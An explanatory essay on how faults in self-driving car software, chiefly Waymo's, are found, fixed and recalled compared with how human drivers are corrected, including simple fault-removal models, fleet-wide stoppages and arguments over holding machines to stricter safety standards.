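# Fixing Software Faults and Correcting Human Drivers: What the Difference Means for Trust in Self-Driving Cars

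## How driving errors by machines and by people are found and corrected

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, with no human driver needed. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs 4,488 of them, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Self-driving cars and people both make driving mistakes, sometimes the same ones. But companies correct cars very differently from the way drivers learn, and much of the argument over how far to trust self-driving cars is about that difference.

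A driver on a freeway might notice the cones around a closed lane too late, mistake them for the edge of the next lane, and pass between two of them into a group of construction vehicles. She might then brake and find a way back out without hitting anything. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes a similar error by seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May 2026, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

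Only the woman remembers her mistake, whereas the seven cars recorded theirs. Six weeks later, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had new software that Waymo had written to prevent a repeat, but Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn.

### What the software does

An automated driving system perceives the road by using sensor readings to identify and locate objects such as trucks, cyclists and cones. It predicts where other road users will go in the next few seconds, plans a path and speed for the car, and then steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo's cars perceive with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and also use detailed maps of the streets they serve.

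Most of this behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components at every stage from perception to the choice of path. One of them, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles scenes that call for some general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, a system that only looked for free space would drive past. This component can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

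Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the learned planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks one or risks a collision. That layer also uses learned methods, so an engineer who wants to know why a car drove between two cones may find no written rule that explains it.

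People often confuse driver assistance with self-driving. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes but needs a person to supervise it at all times. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, puts such systems at Level 2 and Waymo's at Level 4. A Level 4 system must handle its own breakdowns and reach a safe stop without anyone taking over, though only within its set area or conditions. The distinction matters for finding errors because when a supervised car drifts towards a closed lane, the person takes the wheel and the mistake may never show up as one. Waymo argued that supervision can hide novel situations in this way, and that only driving with nobody at the wheel reveals them. The company has a commercial reason to say so, since some of its rivals are trying to reach full automation from driver assistance, but the point about hidden errors seems right.

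Robotaxi companies use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to requests from the car without driving it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 of these agents on duty at any one time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators about the practice that month, described the role as important and little understood.

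Remote assistance can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes these events. Changing the driving software alone would not correct the agent's answer. The company would have to retrain people, or change what the car asks them and when.

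### Faults, failures and repetition

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a flaw in the design or software, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour on the road when something triggers that flaw. In the Bay Area case, the failure was driving between the cones. Waymo gave the regulator two possible faults: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

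Seven cars failed on 18 May, but the recall report covers 3,871 vehicles and gives the estimated share with the defect as 100 per cent. That share is often much lower in a recall for a badly cast metal part, because only some of the castings are faulty. With software, every car running the same version has the same flaw, including cars that have never met the situation that triggers it.

Software does not wear out. A brake pad gets thinner with every stop until it fails, but a program is the same on its millionth mile as on its first. If it handles a situation wrongly, it would have done so on the day of its release. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, concludes from this that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, into the coding, where it stays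 latent and is harder to deal with.

Cars running the same software therefore tend to fail the same way in the same situation, so a shared failure can affect many of them at once. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day. A month earlier, on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones five times in a single day. Seven human drivers in one closed lane would more likely have been there for several different reasons.

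Software may behave differently in situations that look alike to a person. Cummings pointed out that a car may drive the same street quite differently in the morning and in the afternoon, possibly because of the angle of the sun. An unchanged program can also start making errors when its surroundings change. She gave the example of a fleet that moves to a city with a different kind of bus, where a model that used to detect buses well may start to make mistakes.

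### How a company corrects a car

The process starts when a person or a program notices an error. Waymo's program, the Critic, automatically flags poor driving in its logs. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists employees, riders, the public and suppliers among the sources for the company's field safety process. Police are becoming another source, at least in California, where rules of April 2026 set up a process for officers to send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

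Often the company limits the cars before it understands the problem. Waymo's field safety committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events, and restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and fix the root causes. Other makers plan to do the same. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a team that works around the clock, studying every manoeuvre in which one of BMW's automated cars has brought itself to a safe state. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut down operation there at once.

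To find the cause, engineers can replay the log, which means feeding the recorded sensor data through the software again. As Waymo noted, the other traffic in a plain replay does not react when the car behaves differently. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded truck behind it carries on as before. Companies therefore rebuild the scene in a simulator where the traffic does react, which is called closed-loop simulation. One research tool, ROCAS, re-runs a scenario many times while altering software and physical parameters to narrow down which of them matter. Not every scenario can be re-run, and *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) sets out a method for automated heavy vehicles that needs only the incident recording. It also draws on a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, which found that failures often span several components even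 where the fix changes a single file. A log makes a failure traceable but does not identify the fault by itself, and Waymo's "and/or" suggests that some causes are still uncertain when the fix is released.

Engineers can fix a fault by rewriting code, retraining a learned component, or limiting where the car may drive. Waymo described a retraining loop in which the Critic flags a piece of driving, the company generates better alternatives and trains on them, and the simulator tests the result while the Critic checks that the fix worked. Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model. This saves a great deal of work, but a blind spot in that model might cause all three to miss a mistake.

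Before releasing an update, the company has to check for regressions, which are cases the old software handled correctly and the new software gets wrong. Engineers do this with regression tests, which are scenarios they re-run after each change. Software can pass a single scenario and still fail when the traffic cones in it stand two metres further on. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) therefore describes a method for turning one failure into a family of controlled variations. Engineers run the whole family after an update to see whether the mechanism behind the original failure has disappeared or only weakened. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running each candidate version of Waymo's software through a set of simulated scenarios and measuring collisions and serious injuries.

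People then decide whether the software is ready for release. Waymo applies twelve readiness criteria to safety-relevant updates and leaves the judgement to internal boards, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), based on interviews across several companies, found no universal pass mark. Engineers weigh benchmarks, requirements and their own judgement, and may limit a release to a restricted area. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies themselves. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) identifies debugging after release as a gap in the research.

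The software usually reaches the cars as an over-the-air update, which they download wirelessly without visiting a workshop. Companies tend to release updates in stages, so that a regression shows up in a few cars before it can reach them all. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026, began returning them to freeways on 25 June, and had updated its whole driverless fleet by 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

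The recall is nominally the last step, but a maker can file it before or after the fix. A recall is a maker's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, for which the maker promises a fix, called the remedy. It need not involve returning cars to a garage. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it had no other owners to notify. In the construction-zone case, Waymo filed on 17 June, a day after the updates began, with only an outline of the remedy, and sent a fuller version on 2 July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed in May 2025, covered software older than a release from the previous November. When Waymo filed its school-bus recall in December 2025, every affected car already had the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For a second closed-lane recall, in November 2026, Waymo was still working on the remedy, according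 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### How a driver learns

If no police officer saw the woman in the closed lane, no official process follows, and what she learns from the near miss depends on her. She may slow down for cones from then on, blame the road crew, or soon forget about it. If she never realised that the lane was closed, she has nothing to learn from.

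A police officer who sees a driver make an error can write a ticket. In California, a conviction for most moving violations puts one point on the driver's record, and a more serious offence such as drunk driving puts two. Insurers look at that record. State law entitles experienced drivers with no more than one point in three years to a discount of at least 20 per cent, so a second ticket can cost far more than the fine. After a minor offence, the driver can usually attend traffic school, a short course that hides the point from insurers. Drivers who keep collecting points get warning letters, and at four points in twelve months they face suspension of their licence. Even without a ticket, a crash can involve the insurer through a claim.

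Most of these steps work by charging drivers money or threatening them with punishment. A ticket records what the driver did but not why, so a driver who was tired gets the same fine as one who was confused by traffic cones. Investigators look for causes after the worst crashes, but hardly ever after a driver mistakenly turns into a work zone and causes no damage.

Correcting a human driver reaches only that person. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo car. Correcting those drivers would take five tickets, and a sixth driver arriving the next morning would not know about them. Some lessons spread further, as when traffic engineers redesign junctions where crashes cluster or driving schools revise their courses. But those changes mostly affect the road or the next group of learners, and do little to change the habits of people already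 driving.

People who accept this contrast draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that self-driving cars will keep getting safer than human drivers, because a company can fix a fault once for the whole fleet while each person has to learn alone. Others hold that the law should demand more of the machines than of people, because a company that puts the same fault into thousands of cars can also find and remove it. Still others hold that the public fears these cars more than the crash figures warrant, because people notice failures that no human driver would commit.

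## The case that a fault fixed once is fixed in every car

The belief that self-driving cars will keep getting safer comes from the way companies correct them. In *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote that we learn something about how people crash when a person crashes, but when a robotic car crashes we learn "a way robocars will never have an accident again". He added that this is not wholly true, and his exceptions are important.

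Developers say much the same. "When one car learns something, they all learn it", Elon Musk said of Tesla's cars, according to Fortune (2015), though he was describing a driver-assistance system. Fortune (2016) reported that Google could use one car's difficult moment, such as a child running into the street after a ball, to train the whole fleet. Urmson (2023), who helped lead the Google project and was by then chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, told a House subcommittee that when one truck met a change in the road, Aurora could share it with the others. Waymo (2023) wrote that with its software updates it was "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

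### The argument step by step

1. The car keeps a record. Its sensors log what happened, so the company does not depend on a driver's memory or honesty.
2. Engineers can replay the record with different software and see whether the car now behaves better. Nobody can put a driver back in the same moment, equally tired, to try out a new habit.
3. The company copies the change to every car, including cars that have never met the situation.
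4. Software does not forget. A driver who slows for cones in June may be careless again by December, but an unchanged program treats the same cones the same way.
5. The fleet has no beginners. New human drivers start with almost no experience every year, whereas a robotaxi built tomorrow gets the latest software.

Waymo gave a small example of the second step. In early 2023, its cars had trouble in very heavy fog in Balboa Terrace, a San Francisco neighbourhood. Engineers ran the same scenario on a newer version of the software and found that the car would now get through.

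Templeton granted that people also learn from crashes collectively, through road signs, traffic rules and road engineering. But he thought a self-driving car would not need the "no left turn" sign that goes up after drivers misjudge a junction, because the car would never misjudge the speed of oncoming traffic.

The third step holds only for cars that run the same company's software. Templeton hoped that rival teams would learn from each other's crashes, since the circumstances would be public. He also explained that they might share little else, because test miles are expensive and a company that has paid for them has little reason to give the lessons away. US regulations proposed in 2016 would have made companies share sensor data on significant incidents, but the 2017 version dropped the requirement.

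### Errors of seeing and errors of deciding

Templeton expected perception errors, in which the car fails to see or understand something on the road, to be harder to remove than some other mistakes. He argued that fixing one teaches engineers little about the rest, because perception errors tend to have similar consequences but different causes. He also expected some crashes to continue because certain tasks are hard, such as seeing through fog or spotting a hidden pedestrian.

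He was far more hopeful about cases where the car sees the scene correctly but chooses the wrong action. Those cases, he wrote, "will probably never be done badly again". The fault behind a Waymo recall of 444 vehicles in early 2024 looks like this kind of mistake. According to NHTSA's notice, the software might inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle, so the cars apparently detected the vehicle but were wrong about where it would go. Waymo had updated all 444 by 12 January 2024.

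The distinction depends on how a company builds its software, though. Templeton believed that large teams like Waymo used neural networks mostly for perception and not for driving decisions. He accepted that a car driven entirely by one network would be more like a person, because retraining it after a crash might correct only that precise mistake. A reader, Mark Dionne, objected in a comment on the essay that retraining is not like fixing a bug, since nobody can prove that the new network has no new faults. Templeton replied that only more naive teams were trying to drive a whole car with one network.

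Eight years later, Waymo uses learned components to choose paths as well as to perceive, so its wrong decisions may be more like the perception errors that Templeton expected to persist. Whether engineers can repair a learned component as reliably as hand-written code is an empirical question that his essay does not settle.

### A small model of fault removal

Suppose a fleet starts with four types of fault, which cause 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 failures per million miles. The company permanently removes each type after its third failure. A type that causes λ failures per million miles will reach its third after about 3/λ million miles. The fleet's overall failure rate is the sum of the rates of the remaining types, which is 11.11 failures per million miles at the start.

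| Fault type | Failures per million miles | Fleet miles at third failure | Fleet's rate after the fix (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 million | 1.11 |
| B | 1 | 3 million | 0.11 |
| C | 0.1 | 30 million | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 300 million | 0 |

The fleet has twelve failures in all, three of each type, however far it drives afterwards. If failures arrive at random, the mileages in the table become averages but the total is still twelve. Progress is fast at first and then slow, since each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many miles. Templeton guessed at a similar pattern in a later essay, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, where he thought that 100,000 miles might make a car fairly competent, the next step might take a million more, and the one after that ten million. Waymo's cars were driving about two million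 miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace, a fleet would need almost three years to remove fault D.

If human drivers had the same four faults, and each person learned only from their own failures over a lifetime of 500,000 miles, a typical driver would lose fault A after 300,000 miles and keep the other three until they stopped driving. Beginners would keep replacing people who retire, so the average would settle at about seven failures per million miles. This comparison understates how much people learn, since they also learn from lessons, near misses and other people's crashes, but it shows what the third and fifth steps of the argument contribute.

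Templeton used this kind of reasoning to argue that delaying self-driving cars also causes deaths. He imagined a robotic car so bad that it kills someone every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. Over 100 million miles of early driving, it would kill 100 people. If those miles lead to a car that kills once in 500 million miles, and that car then replaces a trillion miles of human driving, it causes 2,000 deaths where people would have caused 12,500. He called for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence" and did not advocate releasing a car as bad as the one in his example. He also conceded that if the cars never become safer than people, the early deaths achieve nothing.

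The model's good result depends on three assumptions. One is that the fix works. If the fix for fault B does nothing, the fleet's rate never falls below one failure per million miles, which at Waymo's 2025 mileage means two failures a week for as long as the fault lasts. A partial fix is much less damaging if the company keeps trying. Suppose each fix removes only half of a type's remaining failures, and engineers try again after every three failures of that type. At 300 million miles, the rate is about 0.05 failures per million miles, roughly a two-hundredth of its starting level, but the fleet has had about 60 failures instead of twelve. Real fixes can fall short. According to TechYes (2026), Waymo cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

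The model also assumes that a fix adds no new fault. If every second fix introduces a new type, the company has to remove eight types instead of four, and the fleet has 24 failures. If every fix introduces one, the list never gets shorter. Templeton acknowledged that software "notoriously breaks by surprise when you try to fix it", but thought the ability to improve it far outweighed this problem. He may be right on average, but a fix for a fault as rare as D could make matters much worse if it introduced one as common as A.

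The assumption I would worry about most in practice is that the supply of fault types is limited.

Suppose rare faults are more numerous than common ones, so that the fleet starts with one type of fault that causes ten failures per million miles, ten types that each cause one, a hundred that each cause 0.1 and a thousand that each cause 0.01. Each group contributes ten failures per million miles, so the starting rate is 40. After 30 million miles, the company has removed 111 types of fault, and no type has caused more than three failures. The fleet still fails ten times per million miles, a quarter of the starting rate, even though the company could truthfully say that its cars never repeat a mistake it has fixed.

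Driving is probably closer to this second version than to the first. Waymo wrote that finding every rare case on the road is impossible, which is one reason it relies heavily on simulation. The number of rare cases can also grow, since a company that enters a new city or starts driving on freeways encounters situations that are new to its software.

### Two recalls that seem to fit

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was driving down an alley to collect a passenger. Wooden telephone poles stood on both sides, level with the road rather than on a kerb. As the car pulled over, it hit one at 8 mph (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). Nobody was hurt.

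In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo traced the crash to an unusual combination of conditions, all of which had to be present. The pole stood within the road, the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface, and the perception system gave it a low damage score. The pole was also in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. The crash does not fit neatly into Templeton's distinction, because the car detected the pole but misjudged how much damage hitting it would cause.

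Waymo updated both the software and the map, and by 6 June, sixteen days after the crash, every affected car had both updates. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reported that the recall covered 672 vehicles, the entire fleet. This is about as close as a real case comes to what the argument describes, since one minor crash led to a specific correction in every car within weeks.

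The recall over gates and chains was slower. Waymo told NHTSA of 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The company had identified these collisions as an area for improvement before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, but it did not release the key software version until that November, and had it in every car by 26 December. Waymo claimed only that this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a weaker claim than Templeton's "never". It attributed the collisions to either how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded, so this recall too may involve both of Templeton's kinds of error.

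NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

### Whether the failures came back

Waymo cars have hit gates and barriers since then. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes the crash reports companies send to NHTSA, has several examples. The one most like the recalled failure happened in Los Angeles in the month NHTSA closed its investigation. A car stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot, then drove into it at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467* (2025).

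Other cases look similar but may have different causes. In Atlanta, a car stopped for a closed gate, then crept forward just as the gate swung open towards it (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-13090*, 2025). In Scottsdale, a car followed an SUV through a raised barrier and touched the arms as they came down (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-15671*, 2026). A car can recognise a closed gate and still misjudge a moving one. If that happened here, these are new types of fault, as in the second version of the model, and the old fix may have held. The reports do not give enough detail to tell.

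Nor can anyone simply compare the number of collisions before and after the fix. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, notes that US reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Companies had previously reported any physical contact, and the new thresholds are closer to those for crashes that human drivers report to the police. The fleet was also growing quickly, passing 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million by August 2026. It could therefore have hit as many gates in those thirteen months as in all its earlier driving without hitting them more often per mile.

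The pole fix is hard to judge because the failure was so rare. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15670* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Phoenix that reversed into a pole at 1 mph while entering a parking space, but that is a different manoeuvre and probably a different fault. If the original fault has not reappeared, that is only modest evidence that the fix worked, because a fault that causes one failure on average over a given distance has about a 37 per cent chance of causing none over the next equal distance, even if the software is unchanged.

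The clearest example of a repeated fault is a more trivial one. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10863* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Chandler, Arizona, that drove east through a gate opening in a parking lot in May 2025 and scraped its underside on the gate's raised track. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11174* (2025) describes an almost identical scrape in the same city a month later. The cars were travelling at 9 and 10 mph. Waymo had a record of the first scrape and the means to update every car, but it may not have thought a scraped underside worth an urgent fix. A company can correct its whole fleet after one failure, but it still has to decide which failures are worth correcting.

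## The case for holding machines to a stricter standard than people

People who would hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers give four reasons: the company could have found many of its faults before release, one fault affects every car, other road users never agreed to the risk, and the company chooses when its cars go on the road. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and several also apply to human drivers.

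### Faults that the company could have found

A driver has a second or two to judge a gap in traffic. Engineers can spend months on how the software handles the same gap, simulate it thousands of times and ask colleagues to check the result. Most people blame someone more for a harm that person had time to prevent, so an error that engineers left in the software seems less excusable than the same error by a driver.

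In her essay for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings called testing, above all on real roads, the key to reducing such errors. She expected companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and clear industry standards prevented it. One of her examples is a crash in March 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a faulty model that predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected its data. Articulated buses run in many large cities, so the error was arguably foreseeable.

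Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raised a similar problem about Waymo and school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he reasoned that either the cars had been passing stopped buses all along and Waymo had missed the problem or not acted on it, or the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025 and Waymo's checks had failed to catch a fault. He argued that a new fault would also weaken Waymo's safety claims based on past miles, since different software drove those miles.

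Hindsight can make a missed fault look easier to find than it was. If driving can expose a thousand kinds of rare fault, engineers could find any one of them by looking for it, but they could not find all of them before release. It seems fairer to ask whether a reasonable search would have included the situation. Such a search would include school buses and dark traffic lights, but probably not a pickup truck travelling backwards at an angle across two lanes, which Waymo's cars encountered in 2023.

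People, too, sometimes have time to prevent a harm. Someone who drives after drinking or after a night without sleep could have foreseen the danger before setting out, and the law punishes drunk driving more severely than a moment's inattention. Foreseeable faults therefore deserve stricter judgment whether the driver is a person or a machine. This principle will count against machines more often, because most of their errors begin long before the trip.

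### One fault in every car

Cars running the same software effectively have the same driver, as the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) pointed out in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. This could matter even if the cars fail no more often than people do.

If 1,000 people each make a certain error on 1 per cent of days, independently of one another, together they make about ten errors a day. If 1,000 cars share a fault, and the condition that triggers it affects all of them on the same 1 per cent of days, then no cars fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

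| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 cars with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days with no errors | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Days with 20 or more errors | about 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with 1,000 errors | practically never | 1 in 100 |

Whether the worst day matters depends on the kind of failure. If each failure is a scraped bumper, 1,000 in one day cost about as much as 1,000 spread over a hundred days. If each failure is a car stuck in a junction and the city can tow 50 cars a day, the tow trucks can keep up with human drivers who cause 10 a day, but a fleet that causes 1,000 in one day leaves 950 cars in the road. Those cars might also block ambulances, which would make the total harm larger than one would expect from the average.

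One advantage of shared failures is that they are impossible to miss. The fleet's bad day comes after about a hundred days on average, and by then the human drivers have also made about 1,000 errors. If the company then removes the fault, the fleet stops making these errors, while the human drivers keep making ten a day.

Real fleets and human drivers both fall between these extremes. Fog, ice and low sun affect many human drivers on the same morning, and most software faults affect only the cars that encounter the conditions that trigger them. If *n* drivers each err on a share *p* of days, and the correlation between any two drivers' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With the figures above, that is about 3 errors when *ρ* is 0 and about 100 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, so even a fault that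 most cars never encounter can make bad days much worse.

A small example of a shared failure occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was improperly towing a pickup that faced backwards and was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The collisions led to the early-2024 recall over towed vehicles. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributed the cars' wrong prediction to the mismatch between the directions the two trucks faced. Neither car had riders, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

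Two human drivers might also have hit that pickup, but the second would have judged the scene independently, whereas the second Waymo car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Waymo began releasing a fix nine days after the collisions, and some cars kept the old software for a month. The fault caused only two collisions because only a few cars could encounter one badly towed truck, but a power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once.

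### Fleets that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it may go and waits at the junction for an answer.

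Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. In all, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo cautioned that the count includes ordinary delays, such as waiting in congestion.

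Asking a remote agent for help at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can fail quickly when many cars do it at once. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, nearly every car gets a prompt reply. At 110, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. People also drive badly in a blackout, but they do not all need permission from the same agents.

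The delays affected emergency crews. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, and its representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a deputy fire chief described a firefighter having to deal with a Waymo car encroaching on an emergency scene.

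Koopman told Fortune that this was an operational management failure more than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Smith also noticed in the images that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to untangle if the company manages each car separately. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. That supports the critics, since the company knew how much its fleet had grown.

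On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. and went out with Apollo Go staff to deal with the cars, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more and that police blamed a "system failure". Nobody reported an injury, but videos showed vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, and was stuck for part of it on an elevated ring road while customer service failed to answer (Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

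The Chinese site 凤凰网科技 attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Shared conditions can strand a fleet even without an obvious fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks near San Francisco's Presidio on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Human drivers were in the same jam, so the cars were only partly to blame. But a human driver with a low battery can decide to leave before the fireworks end.

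### Road users who never agreed

A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but the cyclist beside it has no say. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quoted a co-author of a book on self-driving cars who compared trials on public roads with drug trials. The co-author believed that if a new drug had caused as many deaths, its trial would have stopped for an investigation.

Sparrow and Howard also started from consent. They argued that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but that their right to impose risks on others is much weaker. This applied to human drivers as well, since everyone who drives puts strangers in danger. They took the strong support for drink-driving laws as evidence that the public resents any risk beyond what travel seems to require.

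They therefore concluded that it is unethical to sell self-driving cars as long as the cars are not safer than human drivers. They also concluded that human driving should be illegal once the cars are safer for other people on the road, because anyone who drives then adds a needless risk and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

They expected lawsuits to push the law this way. Someone injured by a person driving a car that could have driven itself might sue the driver for taking over, or the maker for allowing it. But they doubted that any government could ban human driving outright, since people keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving. They thought it more likely that new cars would have no manual option, or that the law would forbid manual driving in cars that could drive themselves.

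The rule doesn't specify which human drivers the cars have to beat. A few young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have a crash risk of 0.5 and the other ten have a risk of 5.5, which makes the average 1. Self-driving cars with a risk of 0.8 would cut crashes by a fifth if they replaced all 100 drivers, but 90 of them would be safer driving themselves.

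Sparrow and Howard acknowledged that philosophers disagree about how safe self-driving cars must be before governments allow them. If only the total number of deaths matters, governments should allow the cars as soon as they are safer than the average human driver. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade one person's safety for another's might wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expected cars that beat the average driver to beat the best soon afterward. They also thought that governments should generally aim to save the most lives, since waiting for perfection would endanger many people to protect a few.

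I think the average driver is a relevant benchmark for people outside the car, because they haven't consented to the risk. A pedestrian can't choose which drivers she meets, so she faces roughly the average risk posed by everyone driving on the street. A robotaxi that is safer than average lowers her risk if it replaces drivers at random, but can raise it if it mostly replaces careful ones. It therefore matters whose trips robotaxis take over.

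Koopman accepted that self-driving cars need not be perfect, but argued that a better average safety record is not enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagined that every car in the United States became self-driving and annual deaths fell from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim was a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. He also imagined robotaxis that never killed their wealthy riders but tripled the risk to poorer pedestrians. He expected the public to reject both, even though fewer people would die in total in each case.

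He proposed several minimum conditions that a car must meet together, instead of one number. It should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars and avoid crashes about as well as a competent professional driver. It should not shift risk onto an identifiable group or have a defect that would call for a recall. It should also follow the rules of the road unless a reasonable person would break them, and never behave in a way that would count as negligence in a person. Koopman and Widen drew up a similar list that also covers industry safety standards and fairness.

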